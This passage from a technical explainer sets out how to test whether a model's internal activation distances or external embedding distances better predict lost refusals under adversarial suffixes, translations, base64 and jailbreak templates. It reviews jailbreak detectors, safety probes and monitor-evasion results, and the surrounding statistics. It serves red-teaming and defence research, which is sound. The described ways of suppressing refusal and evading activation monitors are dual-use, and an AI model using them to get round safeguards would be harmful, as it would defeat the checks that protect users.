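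| Adversarial suffix | About the same as with a random suffix | Weak | Often an answer |

Comparing the two suffixes is most useful to the tester. If external distance rises equally for both but refusal falls only for the optimized suffix, the distance reflects the added text rather than the reason refusal fell. The tester should also check what the model wrote, since Orgad and colleagues found that a suffix can make a model go off topic instead of giving harmful help.

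### The request can still look harmful

Refusal seems to depend heavily on the same formatting tokens that suffixes affect. When Zhao and colleagues removed those tokens from prompts with no suffix, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, and by 15 to 17 percentage points in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B.

Zhao and colleagues found that, with adversarial suffixes, the refusal score at the end of the input generally fell below zero, while the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction sometimes stayed high. A detector based on the harmfulness score flagged 91% to 100% of the requests with suffixes that the three models had answered. Internal distance at the end of the instruction could therefore be small even when the model no longer refuses.

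The detector was not tested on harmless requests with suffixes, so some of its accuracy could come from recognizing the suffix. But Llama Guard 3, a separate moderation model, also recognized at least 97.8% of the harmful requests with suffixes, which suggests that an external model can still detect the harmful meaning. This result also counts against the claim in *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) that text-based moderation models are blind to such suffixes.

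The separation between harmfulness and refusal may not hold for every suffix. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) split activations into individual features and found that certain suffix tokens affect the refusal features much as suppressing the harm features does. Some suffixes may therefore weaken refusal partly by suppressing the harm features.

### Both kinds of similarity on the same requests

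*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the comparison the tester wants. It investigates why a suffix made for one request sometimes works on another. It tests 10,000 suffixes on 99 other requests each, giving 990,000 combinations for each of four models.

They measured the similarity between the original request and the request with the suffix added, once with the evaluated model's activations and once with all-mpnet-base-v2, an external embedding model. They also measured how far the suffix moved the request's activation away from refusal along the refusal direction, and how far it moved the activation in all other directions.

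The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure, taken separately, multiplied the odds of a harmful answer. The values are converted from the published coefficients.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External similarity between requests | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 1.17 |
| Internal similarity between requests | 1.92 | 1.06 | 1.86 | 1.31 |
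| Shift in other directions | 4.2 | 1.08 | 12.7 | 2.9 |
| Push away from refusal | 13 | 18 | 35 | 3.6 |

Internal similarity predicted success better than external similarity in every model, but it explained at most 4.8% of the variation, and external similarity at most 0.6%. The push, the shift in other directions and the request's starting position along the refusal direction together explained between 19% and 69%.

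This is some evidence for internal measures, but it doesn't settle the tester's question. The similarities are between two requests without suffixes, not between a suffixed prompt and a reference set, and the outcome is a harmful answer rather than a refusal. The push also has an unfair advantage because it is computed from activations with the suffix in place. Ball and colleagues didn't run the matching external test, which would measure how far the suffix moved the prompt in the external embedding space.

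Their results do support measuring distance along the refusal direction. If a request starts at position $s$ along this direction and the suffix pushes it back by $\Delta$, it ends up at $s-\Delta$, the position measured by the directional distance described earlier. Whole-space distance also includes shifts in other directions. When Ball and colleagues accounted for the push and the starting position, larger shifts in other directions went with more harmful answers in Qwen and Llama 3.2 but fewer in Vicuna and Llama 2. Whole-space distance may therefore predict lost refusals mainly because it tends to increase with the push.

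A model can also refuse one prompt but not another a small distance away. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) argues that prompts that get past refusal are thinly scattered among similar ones that fail, since finding one takes many attempts. Adding suitable noise to a successful prompt's token vectors could make the model refuse again. A prompt's nearest neighbours may therefore be a poor guide to whether the model will refuse it.

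### A detector of unusual refusal signals

Derya and Sunar built a detector called RTV that measures how unusual a prompt's refusal signal is. It uses 15 numbers, the cosine similarities between the refusal direction and the activations at three layers and the last five tokens:

$$F_{l,p}(x)=\cos\big(\mathbf r_l,\mathbf h_l^{(p)}(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf r_l$ is the refusal direction at layer $l$ and $\mathbf h_l^{(p)}(x)$ is the activation at token position $p$. Derya and Sunar computed these numbers for 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts in Llama 3 8B. RTV measures a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance to each group and keeps the smaller one:

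$$M(x)=\min\big(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\,d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big)$$

RTV flags a prompt if $M(x)$ is above a threshold. The main test used 164 suffixed prompts that Derya and Sunar had optimized to get past an earlier detector, *JBShield* (2025). These prompts had a median score of 7.1, compared with 2.7 for both ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful prompts. RTV detected all 164 when the threshold was set for 5% false alarms, and 81.1% of them when it was set for 1%. The AUROC was 0.99.

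RTV did less well on standard attacks, in a test with 50 prompts of each kind. It detected 88% of prompts with ordinary adversarial suffixes, compared with 98% for JBShield, which had been given examples of the attack. RTV detected 58% of fluent prompts refined by another language model and 100% of prompts in Zulu and base64.

The false alarm rate was 7% on harmless prompts and 3% on plain harmful ones. Derya and Sunar state in an appendix that they set the threshold on these same test prompts to give a combined rate of 5%, which makes the figures less informative. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and they report no results for harmless prompts in Zulu, in base64 or with random suffixes, so RTV might flag any prompt in Zulu, harmful or not. All the results come from one model.

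Even a perfect score at detecting attacks wouldn't show that RTV predicts refusal. The following example uses invented distances and a threshold of 4.7, close to the one in the paper:

| Prompt | Distance to harmless group | Distance to harmful group | RTV score | Flagged? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I make bread?" | 2.5 | 9 | 2.5 | No | Answer |
| Plain harmful request | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | No | Refusal |
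| Suffixed request between the groups | 7 | 8 | 7 | Yes | Answer |
| Suffixed request near the harmless group | 3 | 9 | 3 | No | Answer |
| Harmful request in an unusual format | 10 | 7 | 7 | Yes | Refusal |

The bread question and the plain harmful request have the same score but get opposite responses, and so do the two flagged prompts. The suffixed request near the harmless group gets a low score because its refusal signal is now typical of a harmless prompt. To predict refusal, the tester could instead take the distance to the harmless group and subtract the distance to the harmful group, as Hua and colleagues do. This gives 6.5 for the plain harmful request and −6.5 for the bread question. Nobody seems to have tested this version against refusals.

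Derya and Sunar don't report RTV's scores separately for prompts that Llama refused and prompts it answered. Unusual activations can also reflect a prompt's format. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* compared the activations of batches of prompts with those of an attack-free set. It found that attacks split into direct requests and requests inside a more elaborate structure, but harmless prompts split the same way.

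Attackers can also optimize inputs against activation monitors, so a result on ordinary prompts may not hold under attack. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024) warns of a similar problem with external distance, since an attacker could write a prompt close to another in the embedding space but with a different meaning.

### Perplexity as a baseline

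Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of each token given those before it. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why this can expose suffixes: part of the prompt is unintelligible, so its tokens are improbable.

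Suppose each of a request's 10 tokens has a probability of 1 in 10, and each of a suffix's 20 tokens has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Adding the suffix raises the prompt's perplexity from 10 to 1,000. If the request had 200 tokens with the same probabilities, the suffix would raise the perplexity only from 10 to about 19. A filter that averages over the whole prompt could miss the suffix, so the tester should also compute perplexity over short stretches of text.

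Perplexity can be computed without a reference set or a comparison of meanings. It would be just as high for "How do I make bread?" followed by random characters as for a harmful request followed by an equally improbable suffix, and it would not detect an attack in fluent English. It's still a useful baseline for both distances. If either distance predicts refusal on suffixed prompts no better than perplexity does, that distance may be measuring only how unusual the text is.

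## Testing which distance better predicts a change in refusal

For each altered version of a request, the tester now has a refusal drop, an internal distance and an external distance. Picking the distance with the larger correlation with the drop can give the wrong answer if the prompts come from several families, or if the tester has fitted only one of the two measures to refusals.

### Four predictions of the refusal drop

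Let $I_{i,f}$ be the change in internal distance when request $i$ goes from plain English to its version in family $f$, and $E_{i,f}$ the same change in external distance. A simple model that uses both is

$$\hat\Delta_{i,f}=\alpha+\beta_I I_{i,f}+\beta_E E_{i,f}+\boldsymbol\gamma^{\top}\mathbf b_{i,f}$$

where $\mathbf b$ holds baselines such as length and perplexity. The tester fits the model with the baselines alone, with each distance added separately, and with both. The score comes from prompts that played no part in the fitting:

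$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(\Delta-\hat\Delta)^2}{\sum(\Delta-\bar\Delta)^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than the average drop $\bar\Delta$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tester gets these results:

| Predictors | $R^2$ on new requests |
|---|---|
| Baselines | 0.20 |
| Baselines and external distance | 0.26 |
| Baselines and internal distance | 0.30 |
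| Baselines and both distances | 0.31 |

Internal distance adds 0.05 to a model that already has external distance, while external distance adds only 0.01 to a model that already has internal distance. Most of what external distance contributes is therefore already in internal distance. If the last figure were 0.40 instead, the two would carry different information and the tester should use both. (Refusal rates can't go below 0 or above 1, so logistic regression on the individual answers is a better model when many rates are near those limits. The comparison works the same way.)

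"New requests" can come from a prompt family used to fit the model or from one left out. The tester can fit the model on some base64 prompts and predict the drop for others, which tests whether a distance identifies the requests that lose refusals in a familiar format. Or the tester can fit it on every family except base64 and predict the drop for base64 prompts, which tests whether the distance predicts lost refusals in an untried format. In the second test, $R^2$ can be negative even if the distance ranks the base64 prompts perfectly, because the predicted drops may all be too high or too low. The tester should therefore also report Kendall's tau between distance and drop within the left-out family.

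### How pooling prompt families misleads

The following invented example has three requests in French and three in base64.

| Prompt | External percentile | Internal percentile | Refusal drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| French 1 | 10 | 60 | 0.15 |
| French 2 | 20 | 50 | 0.10 |
| French 3 | 30 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Base64 1 | 70 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Base64 2 | 80 | 50 | 0.70 |
| Base64 3 | 90 | 40 | 0.65 |

Across all six prompts, the correlation with the refusal drop is 0.92 for external distance and 0.13 for internal distance. Within each family, it is −1 for external distance and 1 for internal distance, so pooling the families reverses which distance has the higher correlation.

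Pooling can also produce a correlation that doesn't exist within either family. If every French prompt had a drop of 0.10 and every base64 prompt a drop of 0.70, the pooled correlation for external distance would be 0.96, even though that distance couldn't help predict which French requests lose refusals. Base64 is still farther away and loses more refusals, but that comparison rests on two families. Anything else that differs between them, such as the share of digits in the text, would correlate with the drop just as well.

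Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on activations to separate malicious from ordinary prompts in 18 datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when he left out each dataset in turn and tested on it. On three other models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Another classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset from Llama's activations 89.1% of the time. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so identifying the dataset often revealed whether the prompt was malicious.

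External vectors have the same problem. In a text-embedding model, the average similarity was 0.635 between prompts from the same dataset and 0.545 between prompts from different ones. In the activations, the figures were 0.751 and 0.662. Fomin describes the gap in the activations as larger, but the printed figures give 0.089 for the activations and 0.090 for the embeddings. Either distance might partly measure whether a prompt comes from the same benchmark as the reference set, so the tester should also treat each benchmark as a family and compare prompts within it.

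Erasing the directions that identify the dataset probably won't help. When Fomin removed the 16 that best identify it, accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions barely changed it. Some of the directions that identify the dataset apparently also carry information about harm.

### Baselines that the distances have to beat

In a pooled analysis, the name of the language or encoding already predicts each family's average drop in refusal, so a distance has to predict better than the name does. The name is no use for a language left out of the fitting, so the tester can instead use the number of tokens per word, a rough measure of how well the model's vocabulary covers the language. Length and perplexity are useful baseline predictors for every family. The text-only baseline should compute perplexity with a different language model, because perplexity from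 the evaluated model is itself an internal measure.

Comprehension is a more complicated control. The model may refuse a prompt less often because the prompt is too far from familiar text for the model to read, and adding the comprehension score to $\mathbf b$ would remove that part of the distance's effect. The analysis is worth reporting both without the score, to test whether distance predicts the refusal drop at all, and with it, to test whether distance predicts anything beyond the model's failure to read the prompt.

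*False Sense of Security* (2025) classified malicious prompts with Naive Bayes, using only counts of single words and word pairs. Accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and mostly exceeded 0.95, which was competitive with probes on activations. This doesn't prove that the probes also relied on vocabulary, because two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways. But high accuracy on such data is not evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

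Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, provides a good template for measuring what activations add. He asked three small models factual questions and trained a probe on the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether the model would decline to answer or give a wrong answer. He then subtracted the accuracy of the best of four baselines from the probe's accuracy. The baselines used no activations, only the question's words, simple measurements of its text, its subject and its expected difficulty.

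The probe's margin was 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3 1.7B, 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, where it was within the variation between test folds. All of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training cutoff, so the probe might have succeeded by recognizing recent dates. Kazei checked this by using only questions about such events, and the margin rose to 9.6 points. The tester needs the same kind of within-family check.

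These margins have a small upward bias, because Kazei compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines. None of the baselines was an embedding model, and including one might have narrowed the gap. The refusals were also admissions of ignorance, mostly beginning "As of my knowledge cutoff", and on Qwen the top tokens for the probe's direction were all forms of "as". So the probe partly detected the first word the model was about to write, which illustrates the advantage of measuring activations at the end of the input.

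### Counting discordant pairs

A simpler test uses discordant pairs, which are pairs of prompts from the same family that the two distances rank in opposite order. It excludes pairs with equal refusal drops. In each remaining pair, only one distance matches the order of the drops. If neither distance is a better predictor, each should match that order in about half the pairs.

Suppose that there are 100 independent pairs and that the internal distance is right on 62. Then

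$$z=\frac{62-50}{\sqrt{100\times0.5\times0.5}}=2.4$$

and the two-sided $p$-value is about 0.016. In other words, if the distances were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time. The Wilson interval for the internal distance's share runs from 52% to 71%.

The difference between the two distances can be clear but small. If the 100 discordant pairs come from 1,000 pairs in total, the two distances rank the other 900 identically. Each distance's Kendall's tau with the refusal drop is the number of pairs it ranks correctly minus the number it ranks incorrectly, divided by 1,000. The discordant pairs contribute 24 to this count for the internal distance and −24 for the external one, so the taus differ by 48/1,000, or 0.048. The internal distance would be the better predictor, but a tester without access to the weights would lose little by using the external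 one.

Noise in the refusal rates pulls the result towards 50%. If the measured order of two drops is wrong for a fifth of pairs, regardless of which distance is right, a distance that truly matches 70% of pairs will appear to match

$$0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=0.62$$

of them. The tester can sample more answers, or decide in advance to count only pairs whose drops differ by some minimum amount.

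### Pairs that share a request

The calculation above assumes that the pairs are independent. However, ten requests form 45 pairs, and each request appears in nine of them. If a bad translation gives one request an unusual refusal drop, all nine of its pairs are affected. The 45 pairs therefore contain much less information than 45 pairs with no requests in common would.

For a rough idea of the effect, suppose the 100 pairs fall into 20 groups of five that each share a request, and that the correlation within a group is 0.3. The variance is then larger by a factor of

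$$1+(5-1)\times0.3=2.2$$

so $z$ falls from 2.4 to $2.4/\sqrt{2.2}\approx1.6$, and the $p$-value rises to about 0.11. The same 62 pairs are no longer good evidence of a difference.

Each pair within a family involves two requests, so real pairs don't fall into such neat groups. To account for this, the tester uses clustered resampling, drawing requests at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. The tester then rebuilds the pairs, skipping any formed by two copies of the same request, and recalculates the internal distance's share. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the shares gives a confidence interval.

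That interval applies to new requests in the same families. To generalize to new families, the tester has to resample families as well. With only four or five families, the interval will usually be wide, as it should be, because a few languages and encodings provide little evidence about all the others.

### Giving both distances the same training

The refusal direction is computed from prompts that the evaluated model refused or answered. Distance along that direction therefore uses information about how the model responded to similar prompts, which raw cosine distance in an embedding space does not. If distance along the refusal direction predicts refusal better, the cause could be this fitting to refusal data rather than the use of internal activations.

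An invented example shows how large the error could be. The numbers are AUROCs for predicting whether the model refuses an altered request.

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Classifier trained on refusals | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The difference between the internal and external measures is 0.21 when the internal one is trained and the external one is raw, but 0.02 when both are raw or both are trained.

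Labels make a big difference to external distances. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) classifies a prompt by its cosine distances to the nearest harmful and the nearest harmless cluster centre in a text encoder's space. Fine-tuning the encoder on harmful and harmless examples raised accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points across four benchmarks. On the internal side, Fomin's trained classifier was 5.8 points more accurate on left-out datasets than a Mahalanobis distance that needed no training. Both results concern the detection of malicious prompts, but if labels had a similar effect on predicting refusal, they could easily hide a modest difference between the two spaces.

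For the raw comparison, the tester uses the same formula and the same reference set in both spaces. One way to avoid choosing a layer for the internal distance is to average over all $L$ layers, as Liu, He and colleagues do in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. They measure how far an alteration moves a prompt from its own original:

$$\mathrm{ACI}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(1-\cos\big(h^l_{\text{original}},h^l_{\text{altered}}\big)\Big)$$

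The external distance is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the same two texts. Liu and colleagues present their index as a diagnostic rather than a measure of an attack's strength, so a large value needn't mean a large drop in refusal.

For the trained comparison, the tester fits the same kind of classifier to activations and to external vectors, using the same prompts and labels. As with the refusal direction, the labels should record whether the evaluated model refused, rather than whether the prompt is harmful. Reducing both kinds of vector to the same number of dimensions also helps (Kazei used 16). With 32 layers and two token positions, the tester has 64 internal candidates and perhaps two embedding models, so the tester should pick the best of each on the training prompts and use the test prompts only once.

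The two comparisons can favor different spaces, because a space that gives poor distances can still support a good classifier, as OpenAI's embeddings did for Tamil. A tester who wants a warning before collecting any refusals in a new format can only use raw distances or a classifier trained on other formats.

### Trained probes on unfamiliar attacks

Classifiers trained on other formats may not transfer well. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. (That makes 10,500, so the total may include the 300 unaltered requests.) They recorded whether each of five open models gave a harmful answer, and trained probes to predict this from activations at the last prompt token.

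On attack methods that were in the training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate for Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Guessing would give 50%, since half of the examples were successful attacks. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. The average accuracy of the linear probes was 79% on Ministral, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning, but 64% on Llama 3.2, 62% on Llama 3.1, 47% on Gemma and 41% on Qwen. Two kinds of non-linear probe did about as badly.

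They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. This is plausible, but accuracy may make the transfer look worse than it was. Each left-out method had 300 prompts, and the methods' success rates varied a lot. The strongest one succeeded 14% of the time on Llama 3.2 and over 90% on Ministral. A probe trained on equal numbers of successes and failures could therefore have the wrong threshold for a new method, as may also happen with probes on ciphers. AUROC within each left-out method would show whether the probe still ranked the prompts well.

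Kirch and colleagues didn't train probes on external vectors, so their result isn't evidence for external distance, which may transfer just as badly. They also measured harmful answers rather than refusals.

In a test of whether the features that the probes found affect behaviour, pushing activations in the direction that a non-linear probe associated with success raised the average rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 21% to 41%, and pushing the other way lowered it to about 5%. But a feature can predict the outcome without causing it, and can also cause it without predicting it, as Ivanova's results for Bashkir showed. The regression and the discordant pairs test only whether the distances predict a change in refusal, not whether they cause it.

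### Identically trained models that refuse different prompts

External vectors are the same for every evaluated model. How much this matters depends on how much the models differ in which prompts they refuse. Chang, Kuo and colleagues measured this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), using 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. They started from 25 data recipes, each with three pretraining runs that differed only in random seed, and safety-trained two copies of each resulting model on the same examples in different orders. They sampled 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and correlated the models' per-prompt non-refusal rates.

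| What two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining with a different seed changes which prompts a model refuses, and changing the data as well makes little further difference. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on another in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the recipe. This difference doesn't seem to come from the automatic judge. In 1,200 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, the gap between these two kinds of pair was 0.156, compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels for the same answers.

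The correlations in the table are corrected for sampling noise, and a tester can use the same correction. The tester estimates the reliability $\rho$ of the refusal drops by comparing odd-numbered answers with even-numbered ones. A distance has no sampling noise, so dividing its correlation with the drop by $\sqrt\rho$ is enough. If $\rho$ is 0.75, an observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.46. The correction is the same for both distances, so it doesn't affect which one predicts the drop better.

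With a fixed reference set, a raw external distance can't explain why one of these models refuses a prompt that another answers. It could still predict what the models have in common, and that is a lot. Suppose one measure has correlations $r_A$ and $r_B$ with the non-refusal rates of two models, and those rates have a correlation of $c$ with each other. Then

$$\frac{r_A^2+r_B^2}{2}\le\frac{1+c}{2}$$

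For $c=0.811$, the limit on the average $r^2$ is about 0.91. For a large group of models in which every pair has this correlation, the limit falls towards 0.811. A perfect external measure could therefore account for roughly four fifths of the variation in which prompts these models refuse.

Much of the agreement between models comes from templates that work on nearly every model and requests that are easy to refuse. Chang and colleagues removed both effects from the results for 1,212 prompts that combined the 91 templates with 300 requests. The gap in correlation between models that share a pretraining run and models that share only a recipe then rose from 0.210 to 0.525. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the remaining correlation between models from different runs is at most about 0.475. Averaged over many such models, a fixed external distance could therefore explain less than half of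 the variation in which combinations of template and request get past refusal.

This limit doesn't apply to a trained external classifier. The tester can fit a separate classifier to each model's refusals, and the classifiers can make different predictions from the same vectors. It also doesn't follow that internal distance explains the differences, because Chang and colleagues didn't examine activations. They have released the models and the labels for each prompt, though, so someone could test it. For two models $A$ and $B$, the question is whether the difference in internal distance,

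$$D_A(x)-D_B(x)$$

predicts the difference in their refusal rates on prompt $x$, after converting both distances to percentiles. The matching external difference is zero for every prompt. The result might not carry over to translations or base64, since these prompts wrap harmful requests in jailbreaks, and the models are small.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a model's own geometry matters. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. For each pair of models, it also measured how often 10,000 ordinary prompts had the same nearest neighbours in both models' activations. When two models shared many neighbours, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. The same was true of some pairs that shared few neighbours, so similar activations aren't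 necessary for good prediction.

Angell and colleagues then trained some models to imitate other models' answers to harmless prompts. This made the models' activations more similar, and jailbreaks transferred better. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation, although imitation can change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to distance.

### Internal features against text-based methods

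Several studies compare a language model's internal features with methods that use only text. All of them test how well these approaches detect attacks or harm, rather than how well they predict refusal.

Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, come closest to comparing classifiers trained on internal signals with classifiers trained on text embeddings. They gave each prompt to a small language model after a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and recorded the last layer's attention weights from the first generated token to each system prompt token. They then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, some on these attention weights and others on text embeddings. The table shows F1 at a threshold that keeps precision above 0.99, for jailbreaks collected online and for new variants that a group of language models wrote.

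| Method | Known jailbreaks | New jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Attention in Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI ada-2 embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| MiniLM sentence embeddings | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Pretrained GPT-4, told to detect jailbreaks | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Safety-tuned GPT-4, told to detect jailbreaks | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Attention features from Phi-2 performed about as well as the best embeddings on known jailbreaks and clearly better on new ones. Those from Phi-3.5-mini performed worse than both embedding models on both sets, and the safety-tuned GPT-4 performed best using only the text. The choice of model evidently mattered more than whether the features were internal. Siska and Sankaran also tried several system prompts for the attention features, which gave those features more chances to do well.

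A more basic problem with using this as evidence for internal distance is that Phi-2 is a separate detector, and nobody measured whether it refused the prompts. By the definitions used here, its attention weights are external features too. Siska and Sankaran argue that attention, unlike embeddings, captures how a model responds to an attack, but testing this would require attention weights and refusals from the same model.

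Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, found that two text classifiers distinguished harmful from safe answers in conversations with Qwen2.5 32B better than four probes on the model's activations. One classifier was a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same data as the probes, and the other was Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter moderation model. The AUROC was 0.995 to 0.996 for the text classifiers and 0.965 to 0.982 for the probes. At thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms, the probe with the highest AUROC detected 98.6% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 19.0% of the safe ones, while the fine-tuned text classifier detected 98.3% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

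The probes take much less compute to run because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. They also did better by comparison while the model was still writing its answer. At that stage, one probe detected 91.3% of the harmful answers, with false alarms on 1.7% of the safe ones. The fine-tuned text classifier detected 57.5%, with false alarms on 16.3%. Qwen3Guard detected more than the probe, at 94.8%, but also had more false alarms, at 5.8%.

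The text classifiers in this study were given the answer as well as the prompt, so they could detect a refusal instead of predicting it. They were also large trained models, and a raw distance between two embeddings is a much cruder measure. The result supports using a capable text classifier when the answer is available, but it doesn't support using raw external distance.

The better approach can depend on the kind of prompt. In Fomin's tests, at similar false-alarm rates of 3.0% and 3.7%, Llama Guard detected 97.4% of plain harmful requests and his activation classifier detected 64.7%. The activation classifier detected more jailbreaks (59.5% versus 28.9%) and more malicious instructions hidden in documents or other data (53.1% versus 27.4%). Llama Guard's training focused on plain harmful requests, so these results partly reflect what each classifier had learned to detect.

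A well-trained text distance can also beat a larger text classifier. Qiu and Li didn't test activations, but on their four benchmarks their method's AUROC was 0.173 to 0.310 higher than Llama Guard 3's. They had adapted their encoder to each benchmark, though, and left Llama Guard unchanged. When they moved their detectors between benchmarks without further training, distance to the cluster centres was on average 1.59 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary classifier on the same encoder.

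The comparison should therefore include a text classifier that is trained on the evaluated model's refusals and takes only the prompt as input. If the classifier predicts refusal as well as the trained internal measure does, the internal measure's advantage over raw external distance isn't evidence that the tester needs access to the model's activations.
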